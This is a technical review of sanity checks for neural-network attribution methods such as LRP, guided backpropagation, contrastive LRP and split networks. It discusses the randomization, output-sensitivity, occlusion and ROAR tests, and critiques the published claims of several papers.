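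These rules also lose information because they normalise positive and negative contributions separately. In the three-unit network from the opening section, the active units contribute 2 and $-3$ to the logit of class A, and 6 and $-1$ to that of class B. LRP-0 gives the maps $(2,-3)$ and $(6,-1)$. The rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ gives the hidden units the relevances $(2,-1,0)$ for both classes. Any other choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would also give the two classes identical relevances, because each class has one positive and one negative contribution, and their relative size doesn't affect the result.

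Cancellation between positive and negative relevance may explain the noise. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but each layer can multiply the sum of the absolute values by as much as $\alpha+\beta$, which is 3 for $\alpha=2$ and 9 for $\alpha=5$. After many layers, the map may be a small difference between large positive and negative amounts, so slight changes in the image can alter it a lot.

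In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2026, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) derive upper limits on the values in such maps. These limits depend on $\beta$ but not on the size of the network's weights, unlike the corresponding limits for the gradient. The rules are still sensitive to the weights, because rearranging the weights in a layer changes which inputs get the largest shares, even though doubling them all leaves the shares unchanged.

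These limits are meant to show how quickly the average map settles when a user averages over many altered copies of an image. The paper's supplementary material compares the gradient with LRP on a statistic for which lower values are better. With 25 noisy copies on ResNet-50, the gradient's median was 434 times that of LRP with $\beta=0$. Almost all of LRP's advantage came from the scale of the raw values, because the ratio was only 1.1 once every map had the same length. With $\beta=1$, the ratio for maps of equal length was 0.5, so letting negative relevance through roughly doubled LRP's statistic. The other two networks showed a similar increase.

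Too much negative relevance also worsens results on occlusion tests. The same material reports this for three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, when $\beta$ is too high or $\gamma$ in LRP-gamma is too low. Increasing $\beta$ to make a map more sensitive may therefore make it worse at finding the pixels that matter to the network's output.

*A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) derives gradients and the whole alpha-beta family from a single two-player game on an extended version of the network's graph, so researchers can compare the backward calculations within one framework.

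### Signed rules in the dense layers only

One compromise is to keep negative contributions only in the layers that distinguish the classes. Sixt and colleagues tested a mixed rule from Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2019), which uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and an alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ or $2$ in the convolutional layers.

On VGG-16, the maps now changed when the weights were random. Random relevance vectors stayed distinct through the dense layers and began to align only in the convolutional ones. The class could therefore change how strongly each region of the image appeared, but not the details within it. In a photograph with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, such a map can brighten the correct side, but it cannot show whether the network relied on the cat's ears or its whiskers, because the fine pattern on the left is the same for every class.

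This may be enough for a user who only wants to know which object mattered. It also means that passing the weight test gives little information about the fine detail that makes the map look precise.

Letting negative values through left the ResNet-50 maps insensitive across the whole image. Sixt and colleagues give two reasons. The network averages over all positions before its only dense layer, so the backward pass sends the same gradient vector to every position. The last convolutional layers also mix relevance quickly across their small $7\times7$ grid.

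### Subtracting one map from another

Contrastive methods restore negative values by subtraction. In contrastive LRP, Gu and colleagues compute one z-plus map for the target class and another for all other classes. They divide each map by its sum, subtract the second from the first, and keep the positive values.

If the z-plus rule had converged completely, the two maps would be identical after division and subtracting them would leave nothing. The method therefore displays whatever difference remains. In the previous section's example of four z-plus layers, starting from each of the two units gave the relevances $(0.506,0.494)$ and $(0.494,0.506)$. Subtraction leaves $(0.012,0)$ for the first and $(0,0.012)$ for the second. These look completely different as heat maps, although they show only about 1% of the relevance.

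That small difference may contain real information about the class, but it shrinks with every layer. After 16 such layers, it would be about $2\times10^{-8}$, too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent reliably. A heat map rescales its values, so it could show rounding errors as clearly as real information. Sixt and colleagues found that contrastive LRP's results resembled the tiny difference between their maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They conclude that the method does not solve the convergence problem.

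Subtraction also makes the output-sensitivity test uninformative. With two classes, each pixel gets a positive score only for the class whose original map is larger there, so the finished maps can never share a highlighted pixel, even if the original maps differed only by noise. The pointing game is a better test here because it checks whether each class's map highlights the right object.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop, from Zhang and colleagues, does well in that game. It subtracts earlier, at the last dense layer:

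$$r=(Z^{+}-N^{+})\,m_c .$$

Here $m_c$ selects the class, $Z^+$ contains the usual positive shares, and $N^+$ contains the shares computed after reversing the sign of every weight in that layer. Units that count against the class now start with negative relevance. Below this layer, the method uses the ordinary z-plus rule.

In the three-unit network, both classes get the map $(1,-1)$. The map now shows the second input as negative evidence, which z-plus missed completely. It still does not show that this input matters far more to A than to B, because the positive and negative shares each add up to 1 whatever their relative strength. Real networks have many units on each side, and two classes will rarely use exactly the same ones.

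Because the positive and negative halves have equal totals, they would produce the same map and cancel if the layers below had converged completely. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect that adding more dense layers would make the maps insensitive again. The method works best when few z-plus steps separate the subtraction from the finished map.

### Class information in guided maps

Gu and Tresp (2019) applied subtraction to guided backpropagation as well. They argue in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* that guided maps contain class information that the usual scaling hides. They fine-tuned VGG16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, chose images with several labelled classes, and compared the guided maps for every pair of classes in each image.

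The maps had almost the same pattern of zero and non-zero pixels, but their raw average scores differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average. Gu and Tresp then divided each colour channel of each map by its sum, subtracted one map from the other, and kept the positive values.

The difference in averages is weak evidence for this procedure, because dividing each map by its sum removes that difference. In the three-unit network, the guided maps for A and B are $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$. Their averages differ by 67% of the larger one, yet the enhanced maps are empty. The enhancement can work only if the maps distribute their scores differently among the pixels.

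Gu and Tresp's experiment with adversarial images gives better support. They took images that an attack had caused VGG16 to misclassify and disturbed the pixels that each method ranked highest for the wrong class. Accuracy recovered more with the enhanced guided maps than with the other methods, so the enhanced maps located pixels that helped the attack, even though the unmodified guided maps looked the same before and after the attack.

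This weakens the claim that guided backpropagation contains no information about the decision. The criticism still applies to the maps people normally look at, because a user must compute a second map and subtract it to see the information. Gu and Tresp also note that the enhancement depends on the two maps having similar patterns of zeros, and that they assumed attackers did not know about the method.

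### Splitting the network into two non-negative parts

A method from January 2026 changes the network instead of the backward rule. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as a difference $f=g-h$, where $g$ and $h$ have only non-negative weights. The rewriting uses the identity

$$\max(0,a-b)=\max(a,b)-b$$

at every unit and leaves the network's outputs unchanged. All negative influence now lies in the subtraction at the end.

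They built three attribution methods on the split network. SplitLRP applies LRP to it, SplitGrad uses its gradients, and SplitCAM multiplies those gradients by the activations. In SplitGrad and SplitCAM, a parameter, also called $\alpha$, controls how much cancellation the backward pass restores. At 0.5, the signals are multiples of the original network's gradients, and at 0 they are the non-negative gradients of the split network.

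Zimmermann and Loho tested sensitivity by randomising VGG16's three dense layers and comparing the maps before and after. The ranges in the table cover several layers and settings.

| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
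| SplitCAM | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.148 to 0.319 |
| SplitGrad | 0.677 to 0.795 | 0.149 to 0.711 | 0.091 to 0.306 |

SplitLRP clearly fails the sensitivity test. Its pixels kept almost exactly the same order, so the lower SSIM probably reflects a change in level or contrast. SplitLRP and DeconvNet would both look more sensitive than DeepLIFT if judged by SSIM alone.

Zimmermann and Loho attribute the failure to exploding gradients, which make changes in the last layers insignificant. The rank-1 argument explains it more simply. When all weights and activations are non-negative, every contribution is positive, and LRP on the split network is the same as the z-plus rule. Splitting the network moves the class information into the difference between $g$ and $h$, so a map of $g$ alone can miss it.

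SplitCAM and SplitGrad respond to the random layers, but less strongly than Zimmermann and Loho claim. They describe the similarities as substantially lower than those of all the baselines, particularly for Spearman correlation and SSIM, but their figures show this only for SSIM. Gradient times input had a lower Spearman correlation (0.082) than any split method, and the plain gradient had a much lower HOG similarity.

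Reducing cancellation by lowering $\alpha$ made SplitCAM's map less sensitive to the weights, as measured by rank correlation. With the layer and the treatment of pooling unchanged, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the rank correlation after randomisation from 0.096 to 0.389. HOG and SSIM hardly changed.

Losing some cancellation nevertheless improved the pointing-game score. SplitGrad's peak fell on the object in 89.8% of images at $\alpha=0.5$, in 95.6% at 0.35 and in only 40.1% at 0, below the 45.8% for random maps. The test used one labelled class per ImageNet-S image, so a method could score well by finding the most conspicuous object. Repeating the comparison on images with several labelled classes would show whether the gain at 0.35 comes with lower output sensitivity.

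## What a failed test does and does not show

Guided backpropagation fails the cascade. But in tests that cover parts of an image and measure how the network's output changes, it can outperform methods that pass the cascade. Binder and colleagues reported this conflict in 2022 and argued that the cascade is partly at fault.

### The conflict with occlusion tests

They tested three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, on the first 1,000 validation images. For the occlusion test, they made a blurred copy of each image and found the 30 squares with the highest average score in the map. They replaced these squares one at a time with the matching squares from the blurred copy and measured how far the network's softmax score fell. Each square was 8 or 15 pixels wide, so together they cover at most about 4% or 13% of a $224\times224$ image.

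Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the score much more than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients did. The gradient methods did better than guided backpropagation in the cascade on the same networks. At least one of the LRP versions let negative relevance through, so the guided backpropagation result is more direct evidence about the non-negative rules.

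Success on this occlusion test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Blurring removes edges and texture but hardly changes smooth areas, so a map that highlights edges picks the squares that blurring alters most, whether or not the network relied on them. Binder and colleagues did not include an edge detector in the comparison, which would have the same advantage.

Zheng and colleagues give another reason for the good scores. In their account, a pixel with a high guided score belongs to the input patterns of many active neurons, so removing it disrupts the decision. It would do so for nearly every class. A stricter test would be to take a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, cover the regions that the "elephant" map ranks highest, and check whether the elephant's logit falls more than the zebra's.

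Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect criterion, because the altered images are partly implausible and covering the images differently would give different results.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A network that has never seen images with pixels removed may fail on them because they are unfamiliar, not because it lacks the missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) address this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their scores, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should reduce the new network's accuracy more.

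Retraining makes a large difference. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images reduced the accuracy of an existing ResNet-50 from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a ResNet-50 retrained on the modified images reached 63.53%.

The experiment used three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), with five networks trained for every setting. A random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges, served as controls. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in percent after 10%, 50% or 90% of the pixels were removed. With no pixels removed, accuracy was 76.68% on ImageNet and 66.65% on Birdsnap.

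| Ranking | ImageNet, 10% | 50% | 90% | Birdsnap, 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 60.11 | 51.10 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 59.73 | 56.30 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 62.12 | 58.29 | 56.08 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 58.47 | 55.47 | 59.76 |
| Gradient, squared and averaged | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 42.88 | 32.98 | 12.40 |
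| Guided, squared and averaged | 69.74 | 52.21 | 15.53 | 38.80 | 16.54 | 5.21 |

Hooker and colleagues write that guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every threshold. But in their own figures, it did slightly better on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points, with 10% of the pixels removed, and worse at every higher threshold.

On Birdsnap, accuracy under the guided ranking rises from 55.47% to 59.76% as the share of removed pixels grows from 50% to 90%. The signs of the scores probably explain this. Pixels with the most positive scores are removed first, so the remaining tenth has the most negative scores. In a guided map, strongly negative scores tend to lie along the same edges as strongly positive ones, and either set of pixels may be enough to recognise a bird. When Hooker and colleagues instead kept only the top-scoring tenth, accuracy was 62.59%, compared with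 37.24% for a random tenth.

Squaring the scores before ranking them puts both kinds of edge pixel at the top. With 90% of pixels removed, this improved guided backpropagation's result by 8.43 points, making it slightly better than chance. The last two rows of the table give results for averaging the squared maps of 15 noisy copies of each image. With that change, guided backpropagation had the best result of all the methods on Birdsnap.

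ROAR also has a weakness that matters for maps made of outlines. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. If the missing pixels follow a bird's outline, they may still reveal its shape.

The ordinary guided ranking also does badly on ROAR in experiments on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports similar results for RectGrad and guided backpropagation, and much better ones for Grad-CAM. The benchmark seems to favor smooth maps, since smoothing alone brought the 2021 paper's own method up to about Grad-CAM's level.

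ROAR and the occlusion test mostly rank guided backpropagation, the gradient and integrated gradients in the same order, so they conflict less than their headline results suggest. Across ROAR's three datasets and five thresholds, guided backpropagation lowered accuracy more than the gradient in 11 of 15 comparisons, and more than integrated gradients in 14. ROAR also shows that all of them do poorly compared with a random ranking, a baseline that Binder and colleagues' comparison leaves out.

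### Which network the removal test describes

ROAR measures the accuracy of a newly trained network, so it shows whether the removed pixels held information that the new network could not learn to get from the rest of the image. It does not directly show what information the original network used. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates this difference.

One experiment used a least-squares model fitted to generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The twelve uninformative features were removed first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, making this bad ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve (75% of the features) were gone.

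However, the fitted model did use the twelve features. All 16 features share a noise term about ten times as large as the signal, and the model gives weight to the twelve because they help to subtract that noise. Removing them damages its computation, even though the retrained model can do without them. The fall in accuracy without retraining therefore partly reflected the original model's reliance on these features.

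So neither removal test settles how faithful a guided map is. Binder and colleagues also object to the cascade itself for reasons other than SSIM's bias toward noisy maps.

### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

Binder and colleagues split the network into a lower part $h$, which keeps its trained weights, and an upper part $g$, which receives random ones, so that $f(x)=g(h(x))$. If changing a pixel does not change $h(x)$, it cannot change $g(h(x))$, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful method must therefore give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

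An experiment on VGG-16 illustrates the point by randomising everything above layer 12, with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, a lake, an area of skin and a lawn received little relevance before and after randomisation, while the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out both times. Maps computed from the sum of layer 12's activations, without any class, already gave low scores to uniform surfaces like these.

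The argument holds for pixels that the lower layers ignore completely, but it applies equally to the gradient, which is exactly zero at such pixels in both networks. The argument therefore cannot by itself explain why guided backpropagation fails a test that the gradient passes. In the illustration, Binder and colleagues used a version of LRP that favours positive weights, strongly in some convolutional layers and barely in others. Some of the persistence may therefore come from the backward rule.

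The argument also does not show how the scores compare among the pixels that the lower layers respond to. Shared zeros can raise the rank correlation between otherwise unrelated positive scores, but they would have to cover about 95% of every image to produce the 0.999 correlation that Zimmermann and Loho measured for DeconvNet.

Binder and colleagues suggest a remedy that would test their argument directly. The tester would compute a map from the activations of an intermediate layer, discard the pixels where that map is zero, and compare the attribution maps of the trained and randomised networks only on the remaining pixels.

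### Skip connections

In a residual network, a skip connection carries activations past a group of layers unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits often stayed strongly correlated with their original values. Randomising one convolution near the top left the LRP map largely the same. The relevance that went through the random layer changed a lot, but most of it went through the skip connection and hardly changed.

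They describe this with an approximation that treats the layers above the random one as linear. The output is then

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x),$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the random weights and $B$ for everything that bypasses them. If the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations, the map also contains a part that randomisation cannot change.

A good objection to randomising one layer at a time is that parameter sensitivity does not require the map to change if the logits hardly change.

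It is much weaker against the cascade, which starts by randomising the layer that computes the logits. Activations from the layers below may still pass through skip connections, but they then reach random output weights, so the "goldfish" logit is no longer related to goldfish. Skip connections also can't explain the failures on VGG-16, which has none. Guided backpropagation also violates the additivity assumption. In the three-unit network, the map for the sum of two logits was not the sum of their maps.

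### Large activations under random weights

The third objection applies to any ReLU network. Binder and colleagues argue that the units with the largest activations below the random layers are likely to contribute most to the output above, even when the weights are random. Maps would then keep highlighting the same regions.

Their Theorem 2 concerns one neuron with two sets of inputs. Every activation in the set $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in $X_S$, and the weights are independent normal numbers with mean zero. Let $L$ and $S$ be the two sets' weighted sums. Both are normal with mean zero, so their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and

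$$P(S\ge L\mid L>0)\;\le\;\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right).$$

For sets of equal size, the bound is about 0.10 when the activations differ threefold and 0.03 when they differ tenfold.

The theorem as printed describes a slightly different event, $0<L\le S$, in which the larger set's sum is positive and no greater than the other sum. This event has only half the printed probability, which is the probability that $L\le S$ given that $L$ is positive. The next table assumes sets of equal size whose activations differ by exactly the factor $K$.

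| Event | $K=3$ | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S\ge L$, given that $L>0$ | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| $0<L\le S$ | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| $S\ge L$, with no condition on $L$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\lvert S\rvert\ge\lvert L\rvert$ | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Without the condition, $L$ is negative in half of all draws, and the small activations then produce the larger sum. Large activations therefore tend to determine the size of the contribution but not its sign. A signed map could keep its strongest scores in the same places while half of them changed from positive to negative. Binder and colleagues accept that the cascade is least suitable when testers compare absolute scores.

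The bound also depends on how many units have small and large activations. If the small activations are nine times as numerous as the large ones, the bound for a threefold difference rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Binder and colleagues estimated the bound from real activations in their three networks and found fairly low values. This is partly because at least 30% of the activations in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are zero, and a unit with zero activation contributes nothing whatever its weights are.

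### From activations to maps

Binder and colleagues use a monotonicity property to carry the result over to attribution maps. If two inputs to a neuron contribute $w_ia_i\ge w_ja_j>0$, and neither connects to anything else, the first must receive at least as much relevance in absolute value. They prove that this property holds for the gradient times the input, for Shapley values (which divide up an output using a method from game theory) and for LRP's alpha-beta rules.

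Guided backpropagation does not have this property. Suppose two inputs have activations of 3 and 1 and weights of 1 and 2, so they contribute 3 and 2 to the neuron. The guided signal is proportional to the weights alone, so the second input gets twice the signal of the first. The theorem therefore does not directly explain the behaviour of guided backpropagation, the method that made the conflict striking.

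It fits the z-plus rule better. Suppose activations of 3 and 1 feed a large number of units whose weights are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. A unit is active only if the larger activation has a positive weight. About half of the active units then send 75% of their relevance to the larger activation and 25% to the smaller, and the rest send all of it to the larger. If all active units have equal relevance, the larger activation receives about 87.5% of the total in every random draw.

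Gradient times input uses the same activations. But when the layers above are random, the signals from them are negative as often as positive, so the contributions tend to cancel. The persistence therefore depends on the backward rule as well as on the large activations.

Khakzar and colleagues' comparison supports this reading, since only the signed versions of their rules responded to the cascade. Noise may exaggerate that response, but the activations cannot explain the difference because they were the same for both versions.

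Zheng and colleagues tested the role of activation size more directly. At each layer of a trained VGG16, they selected either the largest 10% of the activations or the smallest 10% of the positive ones, and passed only these back to the input with guided backpropagation, RectGrad or the z-plus rule. They measured how well each resulting map aligned with the image.

When the starting layer was low in the network, large and small activations gave clearly different results. The difference shrank as the starting layer moved up and disappeared in the higher layers, where the maps from both converged on the original map. Zheng and colleagues conclude that activation size is not the deciding factor.

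The experiment rules out one explanation for why the maps stay the same, which is that the largest activations at the top of the network keep dominating. Large activations further down could still matter, because the signal passes through the lower layers on its way to the image, and those layers may turn it into much the same map whichever units it starts from.

### What survives of the cascade

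Maps that barely change when weights are randomized can still change when weights are altered in other ways. Zheng and colleagues showed this by setting most weights in the upper layers of VGG16 to zero instead of randomizing them. In a dense layer, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs, or about 10 units out of 4,096. In the convolutional layers, they kept only the first row and column of each kernel. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had left them largely intact.

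Binder and colleagues keep the cascade as a yes-or-no check and explicitly accept the principle behind it, that changing a model's parameters should change its behaviour and therefore the explanation. They object to discarding a method solely because it fails the cascade.

They also doubt the cascade's practical relevance because nobody deploys a partly random network, but the test uses that network only as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If a heat map looks the same when the upper layers are random, it cannot have come from what those layers learned.

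Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the tests are inadequate for tasks that depend on the data or the model, such as finding outliers, debugging, or explaining the relationship a model has learned between inputs and outputs. This does not rule out other uses, such as examining an early layer's filters.

### The failure without any random weights

The objections to randomisation barely affect the output-sensitivity results. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the true class and a random class using a trained VGG-16 with all its weights intact. Their comparison therefore did not depend on whether randomising a layer changes the network, and the logits for the two classes were different functions of the image.

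Skip connections cannot explain the near-identical maps, since VGG-16 has none. Theorem 2 does not apply, because it averages over random draws of weights and the network's output weights are learned. The argument about ignored pixels partly applies. If the lower layers ignore a lake, the maps for all classes should leave it blank. This would explain the blank areas that the maps share, but not equal scores on a cat and a dog when the lower layers respond to both.

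A tester who suspects that the cascading randomization test is unfair to a method can run the output-sensitivity test on the same network. If the method also produces the same map for different logits, flaws in the randomization test can't explain that failure.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Whether a map changes after randomisation also depends on what the network learned to do. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may represent the image well enough for its map to highlight the digit, as the trained network's map should, so the two maps can match even if the method is sensitive to the network. Something similar may happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object.

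They describe this as confounding. The task influences both the trained network and the images on which the tester computes the maps, so the effect of the network on the map has to be worked out separately for each task. With $\theta_t$ for the weights learned on task $t$ and $\theta'$ for random weights, their corrected measure is

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \Pr(t\mid x)\,\bigl[\phi(x,\theta_t)-\phi(x,\theta')\bigr].$$

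They then built tasks on which the trained and random maps ought to differ:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell whether anything was missing. The guided map of an intact digit differed clearly from that of a random network.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The guided maps highlighted the shape in one network and the digit in the other.
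- **Paired photographs.** They joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by the member from a fixed group of five classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy. Its guided map highlighted only the espresso, whereas a random network and the network before fine-tuning highlighted both pictures.

The plain gradient passed as well, so they see no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

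The experiments refute the claim that guided maps never depend on training, but they do not show that the maps depend on the layers that distinguish between classes. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with completely random ones, or with a network before fine-tuning. The trained convolutional layers may have learned to filter out the irrelevant object, and guided maps are known to depend on those layers. Randomising only the last layer of the shape network would show whether the maps also depend on the dense layers.

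The paired photographs do not test output sensitivity either. The network has no output for "baboon", so the tester cannot compute a baboon map and check whether the highlight moves.

The corrected measure is also easy to pass. Suppose the ordinary digit task and the half-digit task are equally likely. Only half of the second task's images are intact, so an intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability $2/3$. If the guided map does not change on the ordinary task, $\Lambda$ is still a third of the change on the half-digit task. One artificial task can thus produce a non-zero result for a method that fails on the task people care about. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suggest that the requirement may be too weak to separate existing methods, but they keep the principle that nobody should explain or debug a model with maps that are independent of it.

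### Images compared with text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the cascade on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative sentiment in the SST2 dataset. They drew ten sets of random weights for each step.

Their analysis mostly covers integrated gradients, with and without the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline. On images, the unmultiplied maps looked random from the third step on, while the multiplied maps kept the picture's structure and had almost twice the SSIM. On text, the typical cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero in both versions.

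They attribute the difference to how people read text maps. BERT represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and the tester sums the scores over this list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

However, the comparison uses different similarity measures for images and text. On images, the rank correlation also fell to about zero after the first step for both versions of the method, so the image and text results agree by that measure.

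Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that guided backpropagation fails on images even though its map isn't multiplied by the input, and they refer to Sixt and colleagues for the reason. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also recommend comparing maps with and without this multiplication, which is of little use for guided backpropagation but more useful for RectGrad, whose map does include it.

### Where low-level features settle the answer

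An insensitive map might still be good enough if simple features near the input determine the answer. In the half-digit task, a network could succeed by detecting ink in the bottom half of the image. If its lower layers responded only to that ink, a map that did not depend on the upper layers could still highlight the right place.

This possibility matters in practice because people use these methods on data other than ordinary photographs. Sixt and colleagues mention two studies from 2019. One used the z-plus rule to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and the other used saliency maps to improve the classification of whale sounds.

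But a user cannot tell from the map whether a task is of this kind. Suppose a network's lower layers respond to two regions of a brain scan, and its upper layers use one as evidence of disease and the other as evidence of health. A map that does not depend on the upper layers would show both regions for either diagnosis. To find out which region supports the diagnosis, the user would need other evidence, such as the two logits recorded while covering each region in turn. The saliency map would then add little about the decision, though it may help the user choose which regions to cover.

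### Positions since 2025

Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that guided backpropagation maps display input information rather than importance scores. If so, a map's stability under random weights is not a defect. But this reading does not justify labelling the map as evidence for one class.

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey trace failed sanity checks and disagreements between methods to each method's mathematical assumptions. They mainly argue that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they note that researchers using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, so that readers can see each map alongside its assumptions.

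A report that uses guided backpropagation would have to state that the rule discards negative signals at every ReLU. Readers would then know not to take a blank area as proof that the network found no evidence against the class there. The statement would not help them tell two classes apart if the guided maps for both looked the same.
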